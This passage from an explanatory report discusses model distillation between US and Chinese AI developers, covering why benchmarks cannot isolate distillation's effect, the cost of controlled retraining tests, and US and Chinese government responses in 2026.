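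Epoch would publish the same scores in both cases. A stable gap is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that distillation contributes little or that Chinese developers would fall steadily behind without it. SCSP, whose report argues for stronger defenses against distillation, also accepts that benchmarks alone can't separate the effect of distillation from that of China's own engineering.

The causes also depend on one another. A better base model learns more from the same outputs, as the experiments with Qwen and Llama showed. Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, because developers need computing power to train on the outputs they collect. If a company needs both a strong base model and a teacher's traces to reach a certain score, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

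A developer could answer the question for its own model by training it with and without the US outputs, much like the test suggested for Leela Zero. This would be expensive for a model the size of Kimi K3, though repeating only the fine-tuning would cost much less than repeating all of the training. No Chinese developer has published such a test, and a developer that denies distilling has little reason to publish one.

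### Government responses

By June 2026, two months after the White House memo on distillation, Anthropic was calling for government help, according to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

In July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some of the collection could amount to theft of intellectual property. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique, according to AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting where it involved such theft, but made no firm commitments. US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies in September. On November 16, Washington said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

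The Chinese government encourages distillation within China, mainly to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing. The government documents that Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to distill American models.

US developers also build on Chinese models, as the s1 team did with Qwen. Because Alibaba had released Qwen's weights, the team got a strong base model without paying for its pretraining. Open weights also let US developers train on a Chinese model's full next-token probabilities, while the Chinese developers accused of distilling Claude had only the text it produced.
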